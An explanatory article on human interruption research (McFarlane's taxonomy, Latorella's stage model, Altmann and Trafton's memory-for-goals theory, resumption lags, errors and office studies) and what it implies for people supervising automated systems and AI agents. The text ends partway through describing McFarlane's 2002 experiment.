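# Human interruption and the cost of oversight: why automated systems are hard to supervise in real time

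## What supervising an automated system involves, and what counts as an interruption

A person who supervises an automated system sets its goals, monitors it, and steps in when needed, but does not operate it continuously. For example, two pilots set a course and an altitude, and the autopilot flies the aircraft. A nurse sets a rate, and a pump delivers the drug. Someone asks a program to merge the duplicate entries in a customer database and does other work while it runs. These people no longer perform the task by hand, but they are still responsible for the result. Engineers call this arrangement *supervisory control*, a term that Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did much to popularize.

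*Human oversight*, a term common in law and policy, is broader. It covers people monitoring, approving, correcting or stopping an automated system, even if they had no part in setting its goals. For example, a safety inspector with the power to shut down a plant oversees it without running it. An *intervention* is a person's act of correcting, overriding or stopping a machine. An *interruption* is an event that makes a person suspend one activity, the *primary task*, to deal with another.

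Today, the program that merges database entries might be an *AI agent*, a system built on a language model that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools, such as searching files, running code or sending messages. Older literature uses "intelligent agent" for much simpler software, such as a 1994 assistant that helped people manage their e-mail. Agents can now take a much wider range of actions, but the person who delegates still has to find out what the software is doing.

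A person can supervise an automated system by watching it work, waiting for it to send an alert, or checking the result afterwards. Watching takes up attention even when nothing is happening. An alert leaves the person free until it comes, but the person can't choose when that is. A later check can be done at a convenient time, but by then a mistake may already have caused damage. Most arrangements combine the three. Pilots, for example, scan their instruments, respond to alarms, and read the maintenance log after landing.

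Supervision arrangements also differ in what happens when the supervisor does nothing. If a person must approve each action, the machine proposes a step and waits for permission. If the person monitors and may step in, the machine goes ahead unless somebody stops it. Suppose the database job involves sixty merges. Under approval, the person receives sixty *approval prompts*, which are requests to allow or refuse the next action before the agent carries it out. At ten seconds each, they take only ten minutes in total, but that time is split into sixty pieces, and the job stops if the person is absent. Under monitoring, there are no prompts, and a wrong merge at number 23 stands until the person happens to see it. Approval can also let errors through if the person answers the prompts without reading them.

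### Why delegation leads to interruption

McFarlane and Latorella (2002) argued for treating all this as a single design problem in *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design*. Daniel McFarlane was a computer scientist at the defence company Lockheed Martin, and Kara Latorella studied pilots at NASA. They expected computer use to move away from direct manipulation, in which a person carries out every step by clicking and dragging, towards delegation and supervision. They quoted Nicholas Negroponte's similar forecast from 1995.

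They argue that when a machine can work without constant attention, its user is free to do something else, which is the point of delegating. Sooner or later the machine needs the user, because it has a question, a result or a failure to report, and this interrupts whatever the user is doing. Human attention does not improve as machines do, so each new delegate adds interruptions that the same person has to absorb. They compare this to the telephone, which made it possible to talk to people far away but also put a sudden loud noise into every office.

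McFarlane and Latorella write that these intermittent contacts "necessarily entail interruptions", which is a little too strong. A machine does not interrupt the user if it holds its message until they next look at the screen, and a person whose only job is to watch the machine has no other activity to interrupt. Their argument does show that when the person is doing something else, either the machine must wait or someone must be interrupted.

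The forecast that interruptions will keep increasing is less well supported. In *Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, an earlier report for the US Naval Research Laboratory, McFarlane (1997) predicted that the problem would worsen as computers became more intelligent. But a more capable system may need to ask less often. The total will rise only if people hand over new tasks faster than the number of questions per task falls, and neither work measures that.

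For the scope of the problem, McFarlane and Latorella rely first on the flight deck. Pilots increasingly supervise and decreasingly steer, and calls on their attention come from alarms, from text messages sent by data link, from each other and from air traffic control by radio. Incident reports and field studies show that such interruptions are frequent and that crews do not always handle them well. One recurring result is a skipped item on a checklist, which is awkward, since the checklist exists to catch slips of this kind. (Incident reports show that something happens, and are a poor guide to how often.)

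McFarlane retells a case from a 1988 report of the US National Transportation Safety Board in which an interruption contributed to a plane crash. A Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit had begun the preflight checklist but had not yet verified the flaps, the wing surfaces that add lift at low speed, when air traffic control called. Confusion about a taxiway and late weather reports then kept them from returning to the checklist. They took off with the flaps up, mistook the resulting emergency for a sudden shift in the wind, and crashed. The call came from a human controller and involved no automated system, so the case shows how an interrupted routine can fail but provides little evidence about machines in particular.

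The second example is closer to delegation. In the mid-1990s a team at the Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence built the Interactive Situation Assessment and Rollup Tool (ISART), a research platform for naval commanders. The team added decision aids one at a time, without setting out to build a system that interrupts. The first advised on the air defence of an aircraft carrier, another worked out relationships among the objects and groups the ship could observe, and a third recognised standard patterns of enemy attack and alerted the user. McFarlane and Latorella report that each aid was useful but added a possible source of interruption or distraction, while the user's work shifted from direct manipulation towards supervision. McFarlane had described what appears to be the same platform five years earlier, under another name and with the third aid still in development.

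The people who built the tool, McFarlane among them, reported this observation without counts of interruptions or measures of performance. It is good evidence that the side effect can arise unnoticed, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Their better example of size is the Aegis combat system on US warships, whose operators typically received several alerts a minute in high-stress operations.

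Designers had little guidance on managing interruptions. The 1999 edition of the US military's general standard for human engineering offered none, according to McFarlane and Latorella's 2002 survey. A set of 93 user interface guidelines from 1984 included the advice "Interrupt with Care" but did not explain how. Sidney Smith and Jane Mosier's 1986 guidelines called for controls to pause and resume a task, signs that a task is paused, and notices that do not disturb current work. The most specific rules came from a program that coached children in mathematical games; one barred the tutor from speaking up on two consecutive moves. Later researchers found those rules useful but wanted evidence for them. By 2000, a list of guidelines for a naval workstation included warnings that an alert is itself an interruption and that the operator may make errors on returning to the earlier task. The survey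 does not cover standards written after 2002.

### Defining interruption

McFarlane had reviewed fields from linguistics to the psychology of attention, found that each had its own idea of interruption, and looked for a definition that would serve them all. The 2002 article defines human interruption as "the process of coordinating abrupt changes in people's activities". He chose "process" because an interruption involves more than a signal. Someone or something generates the signal, a person receives and interprets it, and the two sides arrange the change of activity between them. "Abrupt" rules out gradual changes, although he concedes that the literature gave him no figure for how quick a change must be. "Activities" includes thinking and perceiving as well as physical action. The definition doesn't imply that interruption is bad. He treats it as one more kind of interaction between people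 and computers, and claims only that his wording is useful.

Deborah Boehm-Davis and Roger Remington defined an interruption more narrowly in 2009, as "the suspension of one stream of work prior to completion" with the intention to return to that work and complete it. This definition is easier to use when timing interruptions because an observer can see work stop and restart. It also explains why interruptions are hard on people, who have to remember what they left unfinished.

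The intention to return is hard to use as a test for interruption, though, because observers cannot see it. *Time is of the essence*, a study in which observers followed hospital doctors in training for 61 six-hour blocks, recorded 968 interruptions and 36 interrupted tasks that the doctors never resumed. In one example, a cardiac arrest broke off a conversation with a patient. The emergency still seems to have interrupted the doctor, even though nobody went back to the conversation. Boehm-Davis and Remington's definition can include this case because it requires only the intention to return, which the doctor may have had. The same problem arises in office work. *Task Interruptions*, Trafton and Monk's review of the research, cites a finding that people resumed an interrupted task on the same day about 77% of the time.

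Other researchers have dropped the condition. Stangl and Riedl, in *Interruption science as a research field*, adopt a definition based on an analysis of 247 publications. Five attributes recurred in those publications' definitions: an ongoing task stops, the stop is unexpected, another task is present, the person means to resume, and the source lies inside or outside the person. The adopted definition requires only the first two. The first matters most for supervision. The working definition given earlier, an event that makes a person suspend one activity to deal with another, adds the third because the supervisor stops in order to attend to a machine. It does not require the person to return to the original activity.

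McFarlane's definition came with a taxonomy of eight dimensions along which interruptions vary. McFarlane and Latorella imagine a person supervising a robotic driver while talking with a passenger, which is a convenient example for going through the dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | In the robotic car |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The person's own mind, another person, a computer, another living thing, an object | The driving computer |
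| Characteristics of the person | Limits of memory and attention, goals, willingness and ability to take an interruption | A supervisor absorbed in an argument |
| Method of coordination | Immediate, negotiated, mediated or scheduled | The car insists on an answer now, or lets the supervisor choose when |
| Meaning | To alert, stop, remind, inform or request supervision; or nothing, in an accident | A request to choose between two routes |
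| Method of expression | Words, tone, gesture, degree of politeness | A chime or a spoken sentence |
| Channel | Face to face, or by way of a person or a machine | The car's loudspeaker or the supervisor's phone |
| Activity changed | Solitary or shared, conscious or not | A conversation, which the passenger also loses |
| Effect | Changes in activity, memory, awareness, attention or social relations | The route is settled and the thread of the argument is gone |

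The list describes what a designer might vary and makes no predictions. It helps separate questions that are easily confused. For example, whether a car should chime is a question of expression, while whether it should chime now is a question of coordination, the dimension that McFarlane and Latorella consider most relevant to design.

### From signal to resumption

Latorella developed the *interruption management stage model* in the 1990s and used it in a simulator experiment with airline pilots. The model divides a person's mental processing of an interruption into four stages. The person detects the signal, interprets it, integrates the new task with the ongoing one, and resumes the ongoing one. The process can end early, and where it ends determines which of five responses an observer would see.

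A system administrator is writing a report when an alert appears about a failed backup. She may not notice the alert, which Latorella calls *oblivious dismissal*. She may notice it without taking in what it means (*unintentional dismissal*), or understand it and decide to leave the backup alone (*intentional dismissal*). She may drop the report at once, repair the backup and then return to writing (*preemptive integration*). Or she may consider the two jobs together and decide how to fit them in, perhaps by finishing her paragraph first (*intentional integration*).

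The first two responses look the same from outside, as does the third if she gives no sign of her decision, but they need different remedies. If she doesn't notice the message, it needs a stronger signal. If she notices but misunderstands it, it needs a clearer one. Intentional dismissal may be right, and the interface can help by showing how urgent the matter is and offering to hold it. If she switches at once, she will want a reminder of where she was, and if she plans the switch, she will want help scheduling it.

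The model also distinguishes four effects that people lump together in everyday speech. *Diversion* is turning the senses and attention towards the signal. *Distraction* is briefly using attention to interpret it. *Disturbance* comes from deciding what to do and either doing it immediately or scheduling it. *Disruption* is the damage that spreads to later parts of the work. A signal can therefore take attention from the work even when the person rightly ignores it, and a measurement that starts only when she opens the backup program will miss that effect.

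McFarlane and Latorella acknowledge that the model assumes the ongoing work consists of familiar, separate tasks that the person can resume where they stopped. It also assumes that the interrupting task is familiar, though its timing is unpredictable. These assumptions fit pilots running through procedures well, but they fit someone supervising an AI agent on an unfamiliar problem less well. The agent's question may be new to the supervisor, who may have to work out what it means before judging how urgent it is.

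Field researchers use coarser categories, partly because they can record only what they see. *Nurses' Work Interruptions and Responses* sorts nurses' reactions into switching to the new task, postponing it, rejecting it, or passing it to somebody else. Latorella's five categories, which describe an operator working alone, do not include passing the task on. Two of her categories cover signals that the operator misses or misunderstands, and these are missing from the nurses' responses.

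### Distraction, multitasking and task switching

Latorella treats distraction as one small part of what an interruption does. Jett and George (2003), writing for management scholars in *Work Interrupted*, instead make distractions one of four kinds of interruption, alongside intrusions, breaks and discrepancies. For supervision, it helps to distinguish an interruption, which brings something to deal with, from a distraction, which draws attention away without bringing a task, like a conversation at the next desk. A needless alarm starts as an interruption but may become a distraction once the operator has learned to discount it.

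Multitasking means keeping more than one task going, either at the same time or in turn. A driver who talks on the phone does both tasks at once. A clerk who stops typing to answer an e-mail does them in turn, and only the clerk has been interrupted. The nursing study makes the same distinction, but uses "multitasking" only for a nurse who continues with the medication while doing the interrupting task. It calls suspending the medication "switching".

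*Measuring the after-effects of disruption on task performance* (2017), a report of experiments from Sandia National Laboratories, instead distinguishes interruptions from multitasking by whether people control the timing. People in multitasking experiments normally have some control over when they switch tasks, but in an interruption they have none. This distinction works for setting up an experiment, but as a general definition it would exclude the negotiated interruptions in McFarlane's taxonomy, where the machine signals that it needs attention and the person chooses when to respond. Control over timing is better treated as something that varies between interruptions.

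Finally, in *task switching*, a laboratory procedure, participants alternate between two simple tasks, such as judging whether a digit is odd and whether it is larger than five, and researchers measure how much slower they respond just after a change. Participants expect the changes and finish each judgement in a moment, so they leave nothing half-done, whereas a supervisor called away in the middle of a report has to rebuild a line of thought. Trafton and Monk point out that switching is a large component of every interruption, but they found only one task-switching theorist, Erik Altmann, who had tried to apply his theory to interruptions. The delays measured in the laboratory, which last a fraction of a second, are therefore of little use for estimating the minutes that an interrupted supervisor may lose.

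### Hard cases

If a nurse attending to another patient in a noisy ward does not hear a pump's alarm, she suspends nothing, so by Boehm-Davis and Remington's definition she has not been interrupted. Latorella's model classes the event as an oblivious dismissal, and the "process" in McFarlane's definition arguably began when the alarm sounded, although no activity changed. "Attempted interruption" seems the best name. The distinction affects researchers' counts, because the pump's log will show one alarm while an observer following the nurse will record no interruption. Researchers need the observer's count to measure how often alarms interrupt her work, and they need to compare it with the log to find how many alarms she missed.

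Suppose a banner reports that a backup has finished while the administrator is typing, and she reads it without stopping. Under the narrower definition this is not an interruption, because her work has not stopped. McFarlane counts abrupt changes in perception and thought as changes of activity, and the definition that Stangl and Riedl adopt includes a suspension of attention alone, so it could be an interruption under either of those. The narrower definition is more useful here, and the banner is better called a distraction, because she didn't need to act on it. The boundary is still blurred, because none of the definitions specifies how long a pause must last to count as an interruption. If she stops for two seconds to work out which backup it was, she has suspended her typing.

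People also interrupt themselves, and McFarlane lists the self among his sources of interruption. When the administrator breaks off her report, unprompted, to check on the agent, she has just as much to remember on her return as if the agent had alerted her. Someone who "watches" a machine while doing other work is repeatedly interrupting herself, and silencing the machine's notices may just lead her to look more often.

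Whether an event counts as an interruption depends partly on which task is primary. *Fatigue-Related Effects in the Process of Task Interruption on Working Memory* uses a definition that excludes events directly related to the main task. For an operator whose whole job is to watch a control panel, an alarm on that panel is part of the main task, so it interrupts him only if he is already busy with another alarm. The same alarm would interrupt an engineer who is writing a manual and only occasionally checking the panel. The people involved may disagree about which task is primary. McFarlane and Latorella cite an office where staff regarded interruptions by customers as the real work and the paperwork as the burden.

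An approval prompt can also stop an agent without interrupting its user. Suppose the agent asks for permission to delete a folder and waits, while its user keeps writing for twenty minutes before she notices. The standard computing term *interrupt* is close to describing this. Electropedia (2019), an international vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines it as the suspension of a process by an external event in such a way that the process can resume, and gives "interruption" as a synonym. But that process is the machine's, so "pause" or "halt" is less confusing. Whether the prompt interrupts the user depends on when she turns to it. *Time is of the essence* counted doctors as interrupted if they stopped work to answer a pager, but if they finished their current activity first, it treated the pager as their next task. By that rule, a user who finishes her section before reading the prompt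 has not been interrupted, even though the agent has been idle for twenty minutes.

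## What an interruption costs the person interrupted

### The timeline of an interruption

Suppose an administrator is writing a report when she gets an alert about a failed backup. She may have time to finish her sentence before she turns to the alert. After repairing the backup, she returns to the report and works out where she was. Psychologists measure two delays in this sequence. The *interruption lag* is the time from the signal that an interruption is coming to the start of the interrupting task. The *resumption lag* is the time from the end of the interrupting task to the first action back on the primary task, here her first keystroke in the report.

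People pause between actions even when nobody disturbs them, so researchers usually compare the resumption lag with the average gap between actions in the same work. If the administrator normally takes two seconds between actions and takes four to begin the first one after the repair, the interruption has delayed her two seconds by this measure.

The measure leaves out the time she spent on the backup and anything that goes wrong later in the report. Monk (2004) found in *The Residual Disruption Effect in Interrupted Task Performance* that some of the slowing continues after the first action. Other researchers record the total time to finish the job, count errors, or ask people how stressed they feel. These measures can give conflicting results, because someone who hurries to make up for an interruption may finish on time but feel more stressed or make more mistakes.

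### Memory for goals

In *Memory for goals*, Altmann and Trafton (2002) give the most widely tested explanation of the resumption lag. They treat the unfinished task as something the person has to remember, and define a *goal* as a mental representation of an intention, such as "correct the total in the second table".

Altmann and Trafton argue that goals are ordinary memories, which fade and get mixed up with one another. Earlier theorists had instead borrowed the idea of a *stack* from computer science. A stack returns the most recently stored item first and loses nothing, so a person who kept goals in one would finish the repair and then reliably recall the report goal.

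In their model every goal has a level of *activation*, and the most active goal at a given moment is the one that comes to mind and directs what the person does. A goal's own history gives it this much activation:

$$m = \ln\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the goal's activation, $n$ is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind, and $T$ is the time since she formed it. Using the goal raises $n$, which raises $m$. When she doesn't use it, $n$ stays the same and $m$ falls by about 0.35 each time $T$ doubles, so the goal fades quickly at first and then more slowly.

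The formula simplifies one from ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking. In ACT-R, each past use of a memory adds $1/\sqrt{t}$ to a sum, where $t$ is the time since that use, and activation is the logarithm of the sum. If the uses are evenly spread over the goal's lifetime, the sum is about $2n/\sqrt{T}$. Altmann and Trafton drop the factor of 2, which doesn't change the ranking of goals.

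To see how a goal gets lost, suppose the administrator decides to correct the total and keeps that intention in mind for two seconds. The model assumes that a person can sample memory about ten times a second, so $n$ is 20. The alert then immediately interrupts her for thirty seconds, during which she thinks of the goal of repairing the backup 40 times (an invented figure).

| Goal and moment | $n$ | $T$ in seconds | Activation |
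|---|---|---|---|
| Report, when the interruption starts | 20 | 2 | 2.65 |
| Report, thirty seconds later | 20 | 32 | 1.26 |
| Backup, at that same moment | 40 | 30 | 1.99 |
| Report, if she had rehearsed it for two more seconds before leaving | 40 | 34 | 1.93 |

When she turns back to the report, her most active goal is still the backup, which she has just finished. The simplified formula overestimates the report goal's activation, because the goal's uses were all at least thirty seconds ago and were not evenly spread. The full sum, on the same scale, gives about 0.59. Her other old goals compete too. Altmann and Trafton call the expected activation of the strongest competitor the *interference level*, and a goal's activation has to be above it for the goal to be reliably remembered. Activation also fluctuates at random, so when two goals have similar activation, she sometimes remembers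 the wrong one.

The table shows why rehearsal should help. Two extra seconds of thinking about the total make the report goal almost as strong as its rival. But a goal she strengthens heavily now will get in the way once she has achieved it.

A *cue* is anything in view or in mind that she associates with the goal, and it adds activation to the amount given by the formula. If the second table is on the screen when she comes back, it can raise the report goal's activation above the backup's. The table would need to add only about 0.06 if she did the extra rehearsal, and about 0.73 if she didn't. The table can act as a cue only if she noticed it while thinking about the total before she left, because the association forms when a person has the cue and the goal in mind together.

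Altmann and Trafton first tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs and must often set one move aside to make others first. A simulation built on the model reproduced the timing and errors of people solving the puzzle. However, people solving it suspend goals as part of their own plan, so researchers needed separate experiments to test whether the model also holds when something else interrupts the work.

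### Preparing to resume

If rehearsal strengthens a goal, a short warning before an interruption should make the interrupted task easier to resume. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues tested this in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (2003) with 17 employees of the Naval Research Laboratory. The primary task was to equip simulated tanks with fuel and ammunition and send them against three targets. The computer interrupted this task ten times in each of three twenty-minute sessions, and each time participants spent about thirty seconds classifying objects on a radar display. Eight participants got an eight-second warning, during which the mouse and keyboard were frozen, and the other nine got no warning. All participants thought aloud throughout.

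Nobody had told the participants to prepare, but those who got a warning did so on an average of 13.5 of 30 occasions, compared with 3.1 for those without one. Of the preparation that the researchers heard, 62% was rehearsing what to do next. One participant said, roughly, that he would adjust the munitions when he came back. The rest was reminders of what the person had just been doing. In 79% of cases, people referred to something visible on the screen, as one would expect if they were attaching their goals to cues.

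In the first session, the warned group resumed faster. By the second, the groups did not reliably differ, because the unwarned group had improved. Even at its most effective, the warning took eight seconds and saved about four. Trafton and colleagues suggested that a warning of one or two seconds might work as well, because storing a goal takes about that long in the model.

A follow-up study, *Task Interruption* (Altmann and Trafton, 2004), gives that suggestion little support. It reports four experiments with 24 students each, using the same two kinds of task and warnings of two, four, six and eight seconds. Half the students could see the primary task during the warning, and the other half saw a blank screen. If people use the warning to link goals to things in view, the blank screen should slow them down afterwards.

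Interruptions had a large effect. The first action after an interruption took 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 1.9 seconds between ordinary actions, and the difference was clear at all four warning lengths. Seeing the screen had a weaker effect. It made no difference with warnings of two or four seconds. With six seconds, the effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and with eight it passed. When Altmann and Trafton pooled the four experiments, the effect again fell just short of significance.

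The lags also did not quite fit the theory. If longer warnings give people time to store cues, those who could see the screen should have resumed faster after longer warnings. Instead, those with a blank screen seemed to resume more slowly. Boredom might explain this, but it would have had to affect performance more than thirty seconds later without affecting the second action after the interruption, where Altmann and Trafton looked for an effect and found none.

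The evidence is clearer that cues help when they appear as the person returns to the task, if they are obvious enough. Trafton and Monk describe an experiment in which a small cursor marking the last action was no better than no marker, but a large red arrow helped. As with the warnings, the advantage was strong in the first twenty-minute session and much smaller by the third.

### Longer and harder interruptions

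The formula also predicts that people take longer to resume a task after a longer interruption, with the delay growing quickly at first and then more slowly. Earlier researchers had mostly found no effect of length. In 1989 Tony Gillie and Donald Broadbent interrupted a computer game with simple arithmetic, for thirty seconds in one experiment and nearly three minutes in another, and found no harm to later performance in either.

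Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (2008), suspected that those interruptions were all too long to reveal a difference, because according to the model most of the decay would already have happened. They also thought that overall times and error rates were too coarse a measure. They had students program a simulated video recorder, a task with many small steps in a regular order. Every few seconds the screen switched to another task, tracking a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse.

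In the first experiment, with twelve students, the interruptions lasted 3, 8 or 13 seconds. The average resumption lag was 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.9 seconds between clicks in uninterrupted trials, and it increased with the length of the interruption. The second experiment extended the range to 58 seconds. A logarithmic curve closely fitted the six average lags, giving a lag of about 1.2 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.5 seconds after 13 seconds, and 1.8 seconds after 58 seconds. People also took a wrong next step in about 10% of cases after interruptions of 38 or 58 seconds, compared with 2% after 3 seconds.

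The third experiment varied how much the interrupting task occupied the mind. One group of twelve saw a blank screen, another tracked the aeroplane, and the last listened to a series of letters and judged whether each came before or after the previous one in the alphabet. The letter task was meant to leave no room for rehearsal. Average resumption lags were 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8 seconds respectively. Each extra second of interruption added about 39 milliseconds to the lag in the letter group and about 11 in the blank-screen group. In the aeroplane group, the effect of length was not statistically reliable, although it had been in both earlier experiments.

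Trafton co-wrote all these papers, so even a few results from other laboratories matter. Hodgetts and Jones, at Cardiff University, interrupted people solving a puzzle similar to the Tower of Hanoi. They too found that people took longer to return to their goal after longer interruptions and after more complex ones. The slower first action is the best established finding, since it appeared in every experiment that measured it. Two laboratories have found the effects of length and difficulty. The benefits of a warning and of seeing the screen during it are more doubtful, because the evidence comes from small groups and the benefits fade with practice or depend on the length of the warning.

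People resume more slowly after longer interruptions, but the cause is less settled. Their goal may have decayed with time, or other goals may have piled up and interfered with it, and a longer interruption allows more of both. Monk and colleagues favour a role for decay. They cite an earlier experiment in which people who were interrupted more often resumed faster, even though each interruption should have added competing goals. But they also accept that interference is a major cause of forgetting, and the people in that experiment may have resumed faster because they had started to rehearse more.

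In a rival account, the damage happens at the start of the interruption. Antti Oulasvirta and Pertti Saariluoma argue that people can move well-understood material into a durable form of long-term memory if they have a few seconds for each item. In one of their tests, which Trafton and Monk report, people read explanatory texts and were interrupted to check multiplications. Readers who had enough time for each sentence remembered the text as well as uninterrupted readers did, but hurried readers remembered less.

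Both theories imply that having a few seconds before an interruption helps, but they differ about someone who already understands her material well. On Oulasvirta and Saariluoma's account, she should lose little even over a long interruption. Researchers still use the memory-for-goals model. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extends it to prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later.

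### Errors

A delay of a second or two is often harmless, but losing one's place can be worse, as it was for the Northwest crew in Detroit who never returned to the flaps on their checklist. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick studied this kind of mistake in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014). Their participants, 300 students according to HealthDay's *Even Brief Interruptions Dramatically Increase Errors*, had to carry out steps in a fixed order and keep track of where they were. In one step, they pressed a key to show whether a letter was nearer the start or the end of the alphabet. Now and then the computer interrupted them, and they had to type a couple of letters before going on.

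Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate of *sequence errors*, in which a person resumes at the wrong step, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. People made few sequence errors without interruptions, so even the tripled rate was low. The shorter interruptions took no longer than a single step of the main task, so the passing of time is unlikely to explain the increase. Altmann thought the harm came from having to shift attention to another task, Medical Xpress (2013) reported.

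After an interruption, people judged letters as accurately as before, but sometimes at the wrong point in the series. This suggests that interruptions did not make them generally careless. It fits the memory-for-goals account, in which a person who has lost the right goal acts on a neighbouring one that is more active. The person may therefore not notice the error, because she carries out each step correctly.

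Professionals also make more errors when they are interrupted during realistic tasks. In a simulator experiment with airline pilots, Latorella found that errors were about 53% more common in interrupted procedures. This is a relative increase, so its practical importance depends on how often pilots err without interruption and on which errors they make.

The best-known hospital evidence is *Association of Interruptions With an Increased Risk and Severity of Medication Administration Errors*, by Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2010). Observers followed nurses at two Sydney hospitals as they prepared and gave more than 4,000 doses. Each interruption was associated with about 12% more procedural failures, such as not checking a patient's identity, and about 13% more clinical errors, such as giving a wrong dose. The study was observational, so a difficult patient or a busy hour could have caused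 both the interruptions and the mistakes. The laboratory experiments make a causal link more plausible because the researchers decided who was interrupted and when.

### Minutes in the office

The laboratory delays last seconds, but office workers often say they lose much more time. Iqbal and Horvitz, in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007), recorded 2,267 hours of activity on the computers of 27 Microsoft employees over two weeks. Their software logged e-mail and instant-message alerts and every switch between windows. On average, each person received about four e-mail alerts and three message alerts an hour.

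People switched to the alerting program within fifteen seconds for 41% of e-mail alerts and 71% of instant-message alerts, and Iqbal and Horvitz treated those switches as caused by the alert. They divided the time away from the primary task into two phases. The *diversion* ended when the person returned to any of the programs they had left. It averaged about nine and a half minutes after an e-mail alert and about eight after an instant message. People spent much of that time opening more mail or looking at other programs.

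The second phase ended when the person had spent more than fifteen seconds in the program she had suspended. After an immediate response to an alert, this phase lasted an average of sixteen and a half minutes for e-mail and eleven minutes for instant messages. A few very long absences probably account for much of these averages, because the standard deviation for e-mail was more than 27 minutes. In about 27% of cases, people had not returned within two hours to the window they had been using.

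Iqbal and Horvitz call the second phase "resumption", but it differs from the resumption lag measured in the laboratory. In an experiment, the computer puts the old task back on the screen and the participant has nothing else to do, whereas an office worker has to decide to return and may forget to. A person in this phase might be struggling to remember what she was doing, or she might have chosen to do something more urgent first, and researchers can't tell which from window logs. People did take longer to return to a window that was mostly hidden than to one mostly in view, as we would expect if visible windows act as cues, but they may also have covered up work they didn't intend to resume soon.

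The same confusion lies behind the popular claim that it takes 23 minutes to refocus after an interruption. The figure, usually given as 23 minutes and 15 seconds, goes back to a 2006 interview that Gloria Mark of the University of California, Irvine, gave to the polling company Gallup. The closest published result is in *No Task Left Behind?* (2005), by Mark, Victor González and Justin Harris, who followed office workers and noted what they were doing minute by minute. When people resumed an interrupted task on the same day, they did so after about 25 minutes on average, and had usually worked on about two other tasks in between.

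The researchers therefore measured how long people stayed away from a task, and people spent most of that time on other work. They did not measure how long someone needs to regain concentration after returning to the task. The study provides no basis for estimating lost time by multiplying 23 minutes by the number of interruptions in a day, a method that would count 69 minutes lost to three interruptions in a single hour.

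The laboratory results can't simply replace the 23-minute figure, however. The curve that Monk and colleagues fitted would give a resumption lag of only about two and a half seconds after a half-hour interruption. But they warn against drawing conclusions about interruptions longer than a minute, and their participants only had to remember which button to press next. Someone who has left a half-finished argument may need to reread several pages. The time needed to recover such a train of thought probably lies between these figures, but neither kind of study measures it.

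### When interruptions seem to do no harm

In some experiments people finish interrupted work sooner. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke (2008) had people answer a set of e-mails and interrupted some of them with questions by telephone or instant message. The interrupted participants completed the e-mails faster, and their answers were no worse. They also reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort, which a measure of total time alone would have missed. The experiment was too short to show whether people could keep up that pace for a whole working day.

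Something similar happened in the video recorder experiments. People took about 0.5 seconds between ordinary clicks in trials with interruptions, compared with 0.9 seconds in trials without. They may have been hurrying, but the experiments' design could also explain part of the difference, because the computer let them work for only three to seven seconds at a time, which left no room for long pauses.

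The effect of an interruption also depends on how complex the primary task is. Cheri Speier, Joseph Valacich and Iris Vessey reported in 1997 that interruptions improved decisions on simple tasks and worsened them on complex ones, and Monk and colleagues cite the same result from the team's 1999 paper. The usual explanation is that a simple task leaves attention to spare and soon becomes dull, so an interruption makes the person more alert. A complex task already takes all of the person's attention, and there is more to remember when returning to it.

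In 2006, Raj Ratwani and Trafton studied simple work more closely by having people copy the odd numbers from a list. Trafton and Monk report that people showed the usual delay on the first number after an interruption, but then briefly copied faster than participants who had not been interrupted, and their eyes rested on each number for less time. An experimenter who recorded only the total time could have found a slowdown, a speedup or no difference, depending on how many numbers followed each interruption.

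Other researchers have found no effect from interruptions. In a study of administrative workers by Fred Zijlstra and colleagues, the harm was hard to detect, perhaps because the workers used the time between interruptions more efficiently. Altmann and Trafton think overall measures can hide the disruption when people compensate in this way. In their own tank experiments, participants' total scores varied too much to show a clear trend, even though the first action after each interruption took twice as long as usual.

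For an employer who cares only about finished paperwork, however, the overall measure is the right one, and a delay that people make up within minutes may not matter. The resumption lag matters more when the situation keeps changing before the person resumes the task. A car at motorway speed, for example, travels more than a hundred metres in 3.8 seconds.

People also get better at being interrupted. David Cades, Trafton and Boehm-Davis gave participants equal practice on a primary task but interrupted some of them more often than others. According to Trafton and Monk, interruptions became less disruptive only with practice at resuming, not with practice at the task alone. Most laboratory participants are new to both the task and its interruptions, so the experiments may overstate the delay for a nurse or a pilot who has dealt with the same interruptions for years. An hour or so of practice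 does not remove the delay entirely. In the last session of the 2003 tank experiment, participants still took about a second longer than usual over the first action after an interruption.

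## When and how a machine should interrupt

Suppose a woman is writing a report while an AI agent merges duplicate entries in a customer database. The agent finds two records for a J. Silva at neighbouring addresses and needs her to decide whether they belong to the same customer. McFarlane's taxonomy lists four ways to coordinate this interruption with her work.

With *immediate* interruption, the question covers her report at once, and she can't go on writing until she answers. With *negotiated* interruption, a small notice appears, and she decides whether and when to open the question. With *mediated* interruption, a separate program holds the question until it calculates that she is free. With *scheduled* interruption, the agent saves its questions and presents them at fixed times, such as every fifteen minutes.

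Each method has a drawback. An immediate question may catch her in the middle of a sentence. A negotiated one gives her a decision to make and something to remember. A scheduled one may leave the agent idle for a quarter of an hour. McFarlane and Latorella point out that using a mediator creates the new task of supervising it, and that a badly designed mediator can disrupt people more than the messages it manages.

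### McFarlane's experiment

McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, tested the four methods on 36 people, most of them engineering students. They played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building. Saving a diplomat meant bouncing him at three different places over about fourteen seconds. Fifty-nine diplomats jumped in each four-and-a-half-minute round.

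A matching task interrupted the game eighty times a round. The player saw a coloured shape and chose which of two others matched it by colour or by shape, depending on the rule on the screen. The game kept running while the matching task hid it.

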